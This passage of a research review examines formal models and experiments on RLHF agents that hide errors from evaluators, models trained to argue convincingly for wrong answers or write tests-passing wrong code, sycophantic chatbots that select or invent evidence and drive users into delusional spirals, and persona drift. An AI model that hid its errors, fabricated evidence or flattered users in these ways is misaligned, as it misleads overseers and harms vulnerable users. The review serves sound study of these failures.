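| 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | hiding |
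| 50% | 50% | −2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | hiding |
| 50% | 90% | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | trying openly |
| 10% | 10% | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1.5 | hiding |
| 10% | 50% | −2.0 | −2.5 | −0.7 | hiding |
| 10% | 90% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 | trying openly |

When the chance of success is 50%, the true returns are 1 for stopping, 3.5 for trying openly and 3 for hiding errors. Trying openly is best, but RLHF selects it only if silence looks worse to the evaluator than an admitted failure, which is worth −4. This requires h > 5/(5 + r), or about 83% here. If the evaluator dislikes concealment more, with r = 5, the threshold drops to 50%. Below the threshold, the agent hides its errors and the evaluator overestimates its work, which is deceptive inflation.

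When the chance of success is only 10%, the agent ought to stop, but RLHF never selects stopping. If the agent hides errors and its attempt fails, the log looks the same as if it had stopped. If the attempt succeeds, the human evaluator sees a success. Hiding errors therefore looks better to her than stopping, however much she suspects it. If she is suspicious enough, the agent instead makes an open attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This overjustification lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

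In a second example, an agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with stopping, success is worth 5 and failure −1. The log normally shows only failures, but the agent can choose to print a long, needless report if it succeeds. The evaluator would rather not read the report, so printing it lowers the value of success to 4. With a 50% chance of success, the true expected value is 2 for an attempt without the report, 1.5 for an attempt with it, and 0 for stopping.

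If the human evaluator assigns probability q to a quiet success when the log is silent, stopping looks worth 5q to her and a quiet attempt looks worth 2.5q − 0.5. Below q = 0.3, RLHF selects the attempt with the report. Above 0.3, it selects stopping, and the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. RLHF never selects the quiet attempt, even though it is the best option. At q = 0.9, stopping also meets the definition of overjustification, because it removes the slight underestimation of quiet successes and lowers the true return. The definition is therefore broader than its name suggests, since an agent that stops isn't displaying anything.

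Lang and colleagues ran RLHF on both examples with a simulated evaluator, varying the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties. The behavior switched exactly where the algebra predicted in the driver example, but differed from the predictions in four cases in the NumPy example. Because the simulated evaluator followed the equations by design, these runs test the calculations and the training, not whether people behave this way.

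### When it helps to know what the evaluator believes

If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could interpret her feedback as a response to what she thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding it, and evaluators approved. A developer who knew about their mistake could conclude that they valued grasping and reward actual grasping instead.

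But even exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to determine the true return from her feedback. Suppose we add some amount G′(s) to the true return of every sequence s. If these amounts average to zero under her belief for every possible observation, all her choices stay the same. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of such changes that can arise from rewards for individual states. They prove that unlimited feedback determines the true return, apart from a constant, only if zero is the only change in this set.

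In the driver example, the evaluator's choices don't fully determine her values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose she considers both cases equally likely and values either success at 10. She would make the same choices if she valued a success with errors suppressed at 110 and one without suppression at −90, since these also average 10. A system that inferred the second pair of values would learn to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

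In the NumPy example, the evaluator's choices leave no ambiguity about what she values, even though a silent log can mean either a successful installation or a hidden failure. Her choices between a failed NumPy installation with Python and one without it show what Python alone is worth. Suppose she values a silent log at 4.5 more than Python alone and believes that silence means success with probability q = 0.9. She must then value a silent, successful installation at 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than Python alone.

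The same division shows how much an error in the assumed belief matters. A developer who thought q was 0.8 would infer 5.6, which is close to the true value of 5. But if q were 0.1 and the developer assumed 0.2, the inferred value would be 2.5, half the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but how small the errors about beliefs must be depends on the beliefs.

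In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Its one failure came from the ambiguity in the driver example. One of its successes had the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes that success to luck.

### Real evaluators and imperfect training

The calculations so far treat the evaluator's beliefs as fixed. Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. For her, J_obs equals J, because when she sees a silent log she accounts for how often this policy hides failures. In the driver example with a 10% chance of success, she would correctly estimate the hiding policy's return as −3.4.

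However, her beliefs would have to change as soon as the policy did. If the agent currently always stops, h = 0 is correct. But at h = 0, hiding looks worth 2 and stopping only 1, so her feedback would reward hiding, and her belief would be false once the agent started to hide. Developers who update their model of her beliefs only between rounds of training could therefore still reward hiding in the next round.

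*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence that beliefs about an agent affect real people's preferences. In its study, priming people to hold different beliefs about the agent's abilities changed which behavior they preferred. The paper gives the example of a labeler who chooses a path because they wrongly assume the agent will act optimally after training, which can lead to a worse policy. According to its theory, labelers should judge behavior in light of the best policy that training can produce.

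It is also unrealistic to expect people to assign probabilities to every possible sequence behind a long log. Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works and how readable it is. The evaluator values an output at

Σ (how strongly she believes each feature is present) × (how much she values that feature).

If an evaluator believes that every program she sees is exactly as readable as it is correct, her ratings reveal only the combined value of the two features. Her rating of a program she considers correct but unreadable makes it possible to separate the two values. In general, the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about different outputs vary in enough independent ways to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

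Lang and Forré also show that developers don't need the human evaluator's exact belief model. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but haven't tested this.

A richer belief model isn't necessarily better, either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the learning system itself must estimate a hidden state from past observations. Tracking beliefs lets the system distinguish histories that look alike at the current moment, but whether this makes the learned reward more accurate depends on how good the estimated beliefs are and on the available preference data.

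The rule for how the evaluator chooses is unrealistic too, but replacing it wouldn't always help. Lang and colleagues describe a case where RLHF misses the best action whichever way the feedback leans. There are three possible outcomes, two of which look identical to the evaluator. The best action usually produces the better of these two, but occasionally produces the third outcome by accident. If feedback favors the two that look identical, RLHF selects the action that produces the worse one, because that action never leads to the third outcome. If feedback favors the third outcome, RLHF selects the action meant to produce it.

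The proof's reasoning doesn't require perfect optimization. It applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so training that stops early can still produce deceptive inflation. Deceptive inflation can also occur while performance improves, so better real results don't prove that the evaluator isn't being misled. In the driver example with a 50% chance of success, an agent that goes from stopping to hiding raises its true return from 1 to 3.

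A more important limitation for chatbots is that the AI's actions can affect what the evaluator observes only by changing the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues' model therefore leaves out, for example, an AI that manages someone's money and assures her that the money is growing. This matters for chatbots because much of what people see when they rate one is its own account of things.

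### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested answers of this kind on people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Limited time is a form of partial observability, since the evaluators would have needed more time to check everything.

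For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple tests that people tend to write.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
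| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. After RLHF, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer evaluating these programs than the ones written before RLHF, so their evaluation errors weren't due to carelessness.

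If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the identity from the proof implies that the approval rate minus the rate of correct outputs equals the share of outputs that are wrong but approved minus the share that are correct but rejected. For the programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount. If correctness had stayed constant, nearly all the extra approval would have come from wrong programs, which corresponds to overestimation.

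When Wen and colleagues trained models on a reward for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This supports the theory's claim that the imperfect reward causes models to mislead people.

But these experiments may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. If they are right about the bugs, the original evaluators' errors are still evidence that such outputs can fool people, but not that standard training produces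 them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on a benchmark called Marketplace. The share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) also became more frequent. The verbal theory predicts these increases, but the satisfaction ratings don't measure what the evaluators believed.

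Neither study can therefore test a threshold such as 5/(5 + r). An experimenter could do so by showing each group of evaluators a different record of how often silent logs had hidden a failure, then asking them how likely a hidden failure is. The evaluators' ratings of admitted and openly hidden failures would give the penalty r. The experimenter could then predict, before training any agent, which groups' feedback should train it to hide errors.

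### Deception without intention

Deceptive inflation depends only on what happened, what the evaluator thought had happened and how she values each. Lang and colleagues base it on a definition by Park and colleagues, who call deception the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In the formal model, that pursuit amounts to a higher J_obs. The agent doesn't need to represent the evaluator, know that she is mistaken or want her to be. Ward and colleagues define deception more strictly, requiring intention.

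The objection to the broader definition is that "deceive" normally implies a purpose, so readers may assume the network has one. An agent that suppresses errors out of habit, because training rewarded that command, would get the same score as one that plans its actions based on what the evaluator can't see. But if the evaluator later gained access to the full record and both agents knew it, the planner would have no reason to hide errors, while the habitual agent might keep suppressing them until further training stopped it.

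A good reason to keep the definition is that the evaluator ends up with the same false belief either way, and we can measure her error without knowing anything about the network's internals. But that doesn't justify calling every agent that meets the definition a deceiver. The subtitle of *Machine Bullshit* uses a weaker phrase, "disregard for truth", which fits a model that produces whatever earns approval. Wen and colleagues' term, "U-Sophistry", doesn't settle whether such a model is a deceiver, because the U means unintended by the *developers*.

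## What do formal models of sycophancy explain and predict?

The evaluators in Lang and colleagues' examples reward deception because they can't see everything the agent did. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, doesn't depend on hidden information, because a rater can read the whole reply, know that it is wrong, and still prefer it for sounding supportive. Researchers have now built formal models of two common verbal claims about sycophancy, that RLHF makes models more sycophantic and that sycophantic chatbots can lead their users into delusions.

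### Why optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula that Bhalla and colleagues used for the best possible result of training on a reward:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)),

where π₀ is again the original model and r the learned reward, but β is now the strength of the optimization, the inverse of Bhalla and colleagues' β.

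Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Writing E for an average over the original model's replies, the rate of agreement after training is E[A·exp(βr)] / E[exp(βr)]. Subtracting the original rate, E[A], gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)].

Training increases sycophancy if and only if the covariance is positive, meaning that in the original model, replies that agree with the user tend to have a higher exp(βr) than replies that don't.

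Suppose 40% of the original replies agree with the user and agreeing adds one unit of reward. With β = 1, each agreeing reply gets a weight of e, or about 2.72, and each correction gets a weight of 1. The new rate of agreement is 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%. Training has added exactly 1 to the log odds of agreement. The same reward would raise a 1% rate of agreement to only 2.7%, so training adds little sycophancy to a model that is already confident of the right answer.

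When optimization is weak, only average rewards matter, but strong optimization is sensitive to rare, very high rewards. Suppose agreeing always earns a reward of 1, while corrections earn 5 in one case out of twenty and otherwise 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and training at β = 0.2 raises its rate from 40% to 43%. Training at β = 1 favors the few corrections that earn 5 so strongly that agreement falls from 40% to 18%.

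### From raters' preferences to the reward

The reward comes from raters who compare pairs of replies. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by pairing each agreeing reply with each correcting one and averaging the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the raters' choices follow the standard model, in which those log odds equal the difference in reward between the two replies, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting replies.

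Weak optimization can reduce sycophancy even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. For example, raters might prefer an agreeing reply over a correction with probability 0.7 for 80% of agreeing replies, and with probability 0.01 for the other 20%, which are embarrassingly bad. Agreement would win 56% of the comparisons, but the average log odds of preferring it would be about −0.24, so weak optimization would reduce sycophancy.

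Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, a model should become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts than when they rate replies to other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

### Testing the direction and the amount

To see how often the reward favors agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and a reward model scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score, which they call positive reward tilt, on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The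 share was similar for three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with positive tilt and fell on those with negative tilt. This result was likely, since the same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the replies. It still shows that a tilt measured on one model's instructed replies carries over to another model's ordinary replies, even though the two kinds of instructed reply may have differed in tone or length as well as in agreement.

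An RLHF-trained model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version before RLHF. This is harder to interpret because the reward models favored correction on most prompts. The theory allows an overall increase if the positive tilts are larger than the negative ones, or if the reward that trained this model had a different tilt. We would have to calculate the covariance to know whether the theory predicts an increase.

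The theory predicts how much sycophancy will change, but these experiments tested only whether it rises or falls. Best-of-N is a poor test of the size of the change because it follows from arithmetic. If every agreeing reply outscored every correction, a model that agrees 40% of the time would agree in 87% of best-of-four selections (1 − 0.6⁴), whatever the cause of sycophancy. A better test would be to use the scores of a model's original replies to calculate how sycophantic it should be after RLHF, and then train it. Real training only approximates the formula, so the prediction could fail.

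### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the training result that prevents an increase in sycophancy. Developers would subtract λ from the reward of each reply that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β,

and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting replies. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the example with one extra unit of reward, λ is 1, and the rate of agreement stays at 40%. The penalty therefore keeps whatever sycophancy the original model had.

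The paper doesn't test this penalty, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy. Developers would need a reliable detector of agreement, and training might reinforce replies that the detector misses, such as those that imply agreement through what they leave out.

Agreement isn't always sycophantic, because users are sometimes right and a model that is unsure of an answer should give their opinions some weight. *BASIL* (2025) therefore defines sycophancy as the part of a model's change in belief that remains after accounting for how the model interprets the evidence. The variable A doesn't make this adjustment, so it counts a reasonable update toward a user's wrong answer as sycophancy.

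### How a rational user can become deluded

The claim about the effects of sycophancy comes from reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

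1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot obtains two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim about the evidence best supports her stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
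4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The user starts at even odds. Each report that supports the falsehood multiplies her odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once the reports supporting it outnumber the others by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if this happens within 100 rounds.

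The simulation ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. An impartial chatbot (π = 0) rarely caused a spiral, and the settings imply a rate of at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1. It reached 50% at π = 1, where the evidence no longer affects the replies and the user becomes sure of whichever answer she happened to favor early on.

If p is the user's belief in the falsehood, the next report supports the falsehood with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π). When this probability is above one half, her belief tends to move further toward the falsehood, which makes the next such report even likelier. The tipping point is p = 0.4 + 0.1/π, or 52.5% when π = 0.8. When π is below 1/6, the tipping point would be above 1, which p cannot reach, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood only through a run of misleading reports.

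A chatbot that makes up evidence could mislead people without flattering them. Chandra and colleagues simulated one that reports a random claim with probability π, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero. At π = 1, its reports are like coin flips. In 100 flips, heads lead tails by twelve at some point about 23% of the time, compared with 50% for the sycophantic chatbot. The difference comes from the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's reply.

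### True evidence and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the sycophantic chatbot from inventing anything. It could still choose which of the two true pieces of evidence to report. If the user states the falsehood, at least one piece supports it 64% of the time. If she states the truth, the chatbot has to report evidence for the falsehood only when both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. For a user at even odds, these average 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. Selection therefore misleads her more than an impartial chatbot would only once she leans toward the falsehood, and it takes a stronger belief to reach the tipping point:

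| Sycophancy π | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent evidence | Tipping point if all the evidence is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

In the simulations, true evidence led to fewer spirals than invented evidence, but the spiral rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 upward.

The other remedy was to tell the user about sycophancy. This informed user initially treats every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π from the replies. When the chatbot could invent evidence, she spiraled much less often, and the rate was significantly above the baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values the rate fell, because constant agreement is easy to notice. When the chatbot was limited to true evidence, the rate kept rising with π, and this chatbot misled the informed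 user more often than chatbots that invented evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that even the informed user is vulnerable, but her risk is small. A conversation can take her from even odds to 99% confidence in a hypothesis only if, under her model of the chatbot, the conversation is at least 99 times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. The probabilities of all such conversations add up to at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so they add up to at most 1/99 if it is false. Because her model is correct, she spirals in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all values of π. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase would harm many people if a billion people use chatbots.

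The uninformed user lacks this protection because she wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial. This mistake causes most of the spiraling in the first simulation, so the phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title fits the informed user better.

Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of the evidence and the other settings arbitrarily, and they don't offer the rates as forecasts for real people. They report that the pattern across conditions doesn't depend strongly on these choices. The model's most testable quantitative prediction is therefore that, among informed users of a chatbot that can invent evidence, spirals should be most common at intermediate levels of sycophancy.

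### Experiments on beliefs and decisions

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a slightly different model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their user also states a hypothesis drawn from her current beliefs, but the chatbot replies with an example generated as if that hypothesis were true. Across many users, these examples follow exactly the distribution the users' own beliefs predict, so the average belief doesn't change, but each user becomes more certain. If everyone starts 30% confident in a falsehood, about 30% should end up nearly sure of it and the rest nearly sure of the truth.

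In a test of the idea, 557 people had to guess a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. GPT-5.1 then showed the participants two more sequences, and they could revise their guess after each one.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
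|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instructions had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but Batista and Griffiths didn't test whether average beliefs stay constant. The difference in discovery between contradicting and confirming sequences could be due to chance, so the advantage of random sequences may come partly from their variety.

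*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a result that looks like evidence against the spiraling models. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions from a set of 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

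When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, raising the 29 points to 59, this convergence weakened, but people still didn't end up further apart than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighs the flattery. More accurate answers on the tasks with a correct solution support this explanation.

Chandra and colleagues' model can accommodate the result. If π is 0.5 and the evidence is true, a user who is less than 92% sure of a falsehood tends to move toward the truth, and so do users who already believe the truth. People with mild leanings would therefore converge. This explanation applies only to questions with a correct answer, but Conlon and Schwardmann also found convergence on matters of preference. Their experiment also doesn't show what happens to someone with a strong belief after months of conversation.

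### What real chat logs can and cannot test

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories. Its labels matched the majority judgment of human raters about 78% of the time on a sample.

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's beliefs. This supports the assumption that a user can receive validation repeatedly. But the label "sycophantic" covers more than π does, because it includes summarizing what the user said, which made up 36.3% of messages and need not involve any claim about evidence.

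*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some support for the feedback loop. It compared a statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other's delusional messages with one in which chatbots don't influence users. The two-way model fit significantly better, but it raised the log likelihood by only about 1%, and with so many messages even a small improvement is statistically significant. A better fit also doesn't establish that the chatbots' messages caused the users' beliefs.

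We can't estimate how often spirals occur from the logs, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of users with less sycophantic chatbots. No one asked the users for a probability after each reply, so we also can't check whether they updated by Bayes' rule.

The simulation also leaves out much of what the logs contain. All 19 users expressed affection or friendship toward the chatbot and treated it as sentient. After a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. Every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds regardless of what is said, so the simulation cannot represent flattery that keeps people talking.

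Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots with transcripts from 18 affected users and reports that they still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals.

### Do users have to be ideal reasoners?

Chandra and colleagues argue that their ideal user sets an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. But even in their own model, a less rational user can be safer. Someone who stubbornly reacts to each report half as strongly (in log odds) needs a lead of 23 misleading reports to reach 99% confidence, not twelve, and someone who ignores the chatbot never spirals. Real people can also ask a friend or a doctor, while the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. (Torres, however, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice, which made his situation more like hers.)

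*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a rival model in which the user has biases and loves flattery. Together with the chatbot's sycophancy, these create two stable states of belief, one of them delusional. Chandra and colleagues get the same split with an unbiased user, so observing that some users become deluded while others learn the truth doesn't favor either model.

How users respond when they suspect sycophancy may help distinguish ideal reasoning from a love of flattery. An ideal user who suspects a highly sycophantic chatbot of inventing evidence soon stops relying on it. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. Two well-publicized cases are weak evidence, but they fit a love of flattery better than ideal reasoning.

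An experimenter could run the simulated conversation with real people. In each round, participants would state an opinion, receive a report and give a probability. Some would learn in advance that the chatbot might be sycophantic. If they reason like the informed user, very high sycophancy should mislead them less often than moderate sycophancy. If they enjoy agreement enough to accept it anyway, the chatbot should mislead them more often as its sycophancy increases, even at very high levels.

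## Can drift and sudden change in long conversations be described by equations?

The simulations of sycophancy follow a user's belief from one reply to the next, and researchers have proposed similar equations for the model's behavior. Some describe drift, in which a model gradually departs from its instructions or its usual persona. Others try to predict sudden changes.

### A system that returns to its equilibrium

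A dynamical system has a state, which is everything we need to know about it now, and an update rule, which gives the next state from the current one. Let D be the distance between a model's behavior and what the user asked for, on some numerical scale. One possible update rule is

next D = D − 0.3 × (D − D*) + noise.

Each turn removes 30% of the distance between D and D*, then adds random noise. D* is a fixed point because, without the noise, a system that starts there stays there. It is also an attractor because the system moves toward it from any starting point, including after a disturbance. The term −0.3 × (D − D*) is the restoring force.

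Suppose D* is 10 and D starts at 20. Without noise, D falls to 17, then 14.9, then 13.4. After n turns, a fraction 0.7ⁿ of the original distance to D* remains, so half of it is gone in about two turns. With noise, D keeps fluctuating around D*. Its long-run variance V satisfies V = 0.49V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in one turn and 0.49 is 0.7 squared, so V is about twice σ².

The long-run behavior depends on the multiplier, which is 0.7 here. At 1, D has no tendency to return to D*, and the noise accumulates without limit. Above 1, D* is still a fixed point, but every deviation from it grows. At 0, D equals D* plus new noise each turn, regardless of its previous value. Below −1, D overshoots D* by more each turn. So a fixed point is not always an attractor, and a quantity that stays within a narrow band may not depend on its previous value at all.

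### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off as a conversation gets longer, though many people expect it to keep growing as small errors accumulate. They gave the same conversation to a tested model and to a reference model, GPT-4.1, which was also given the user's original goal. They measured drift as D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

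In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns. Each version had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while new messages asked the model to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In the other task, which used the τ-bench benchmark, models played shop or airline customers who had fixed goals. The tested models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. Some runs included two reminders of the goal during the conversation.

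Divergence didn't grow steadily in either task. For the simulated customers, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6–12%. Another language model rated how well the customers kept to their goals, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4 with reminders. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles into an equilibrium that can be controlled.

To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

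change in D = a + bD.

The change is zero at D = −a/b. The multiplier is 1 + b, so our recurrence, with a multiplier of 0.7, would have a slope b of −0.3. The estimates below apparently come from the rewriting task.

| Model | Slope b | Multiplier | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
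| Llama-3.1-70B with reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The negative slopes that Dongre and colleagues interpret as evidence of a restoring force can also arise without one. After a die lands on six, for example, the next roll is lower by 2.5 on average, although no force pulls it down. For independent rolls, the slope is −1 and the line accounts for half of the variation in the changes. For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slopes are close to −1 and the line accounts for 49%. These results look like independent draws around an average, with no sign that divergence at one turn affects divergence at the next.

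The slope for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders is even harder to reconcile with the theory, but it is probably unreliable, because an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to estimate it from. Taken literally, the slope would mean that each deviation from 17.6 changes sign and grows by 44% every turn, so 17.6 would not be an attractor.

The paper reports that reminders consistently lowered the equilibria, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B went up. Under the recurrence, a single reminder wouldn't change the equilibrium. It would lower D once, and half of that reduction would be gone about two turns later. Keeping D lower by 10 would require subtracting 3 on every turn. Measuring how quickly divergence returns after a reminder would therefore test the restoring force better than the regression does, although a reminder that stays in the conversation may keep having an effect.

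The level of D is also hard to interpret, because two models can keep to a goal equally well but choose different words, which gives a positive divergence on every turn. Llama-3.1-70B's equilibrium of 15 could be mostly a constant difference in style from GPT-4.1. The best-supported finding is that divergence didn't grow uncontrollably within these short conversations.

### Following a persona along one direction

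*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracks personas directly in a model's activations. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the model's ordinary answers minus the average across the characters. A reply's position along this direction indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

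Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever language model played the user.

Replies were especially likely to fall far from the Assistant end after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular author's voice or disclosed emotional distress. Technical questions, editing and tasks with clear limits kept the model in its usual persona.

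The average position in these conversations slides gradually toward a new level, much as D does in the recurrence. But the same curve could come from a model that has no tendency to move by itself. A rule that covers both possibilities is

next position = m × current position + effect of the next user message + noise.

If m is close to 1, a model that has left its usual persona stays away for a long time, even after the user returns to ordinary questions. If m is 0, the position depends only on the latest message, so gradual drift means the user's messages are gradually becoming more unusual.

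To find out what determines the position, Lu and colleagues converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but for only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position.

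That is plausible, but these two figures aren't enough to establish it. They are compatible with m = 0. In that case, the change between two replies would depend on the last two messages, so the latest message alone would predict it poorly, especially if the two were similar. For example, if the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and the effects of successive messages correlate at about 0.56, the latest message will account for about 10% of the variation in the change. But a larger m could give similar figures, because messages in the same conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also carries information about the earlier ones that moved the model. A regression that includes both the latest message and the previous position would estimate m.

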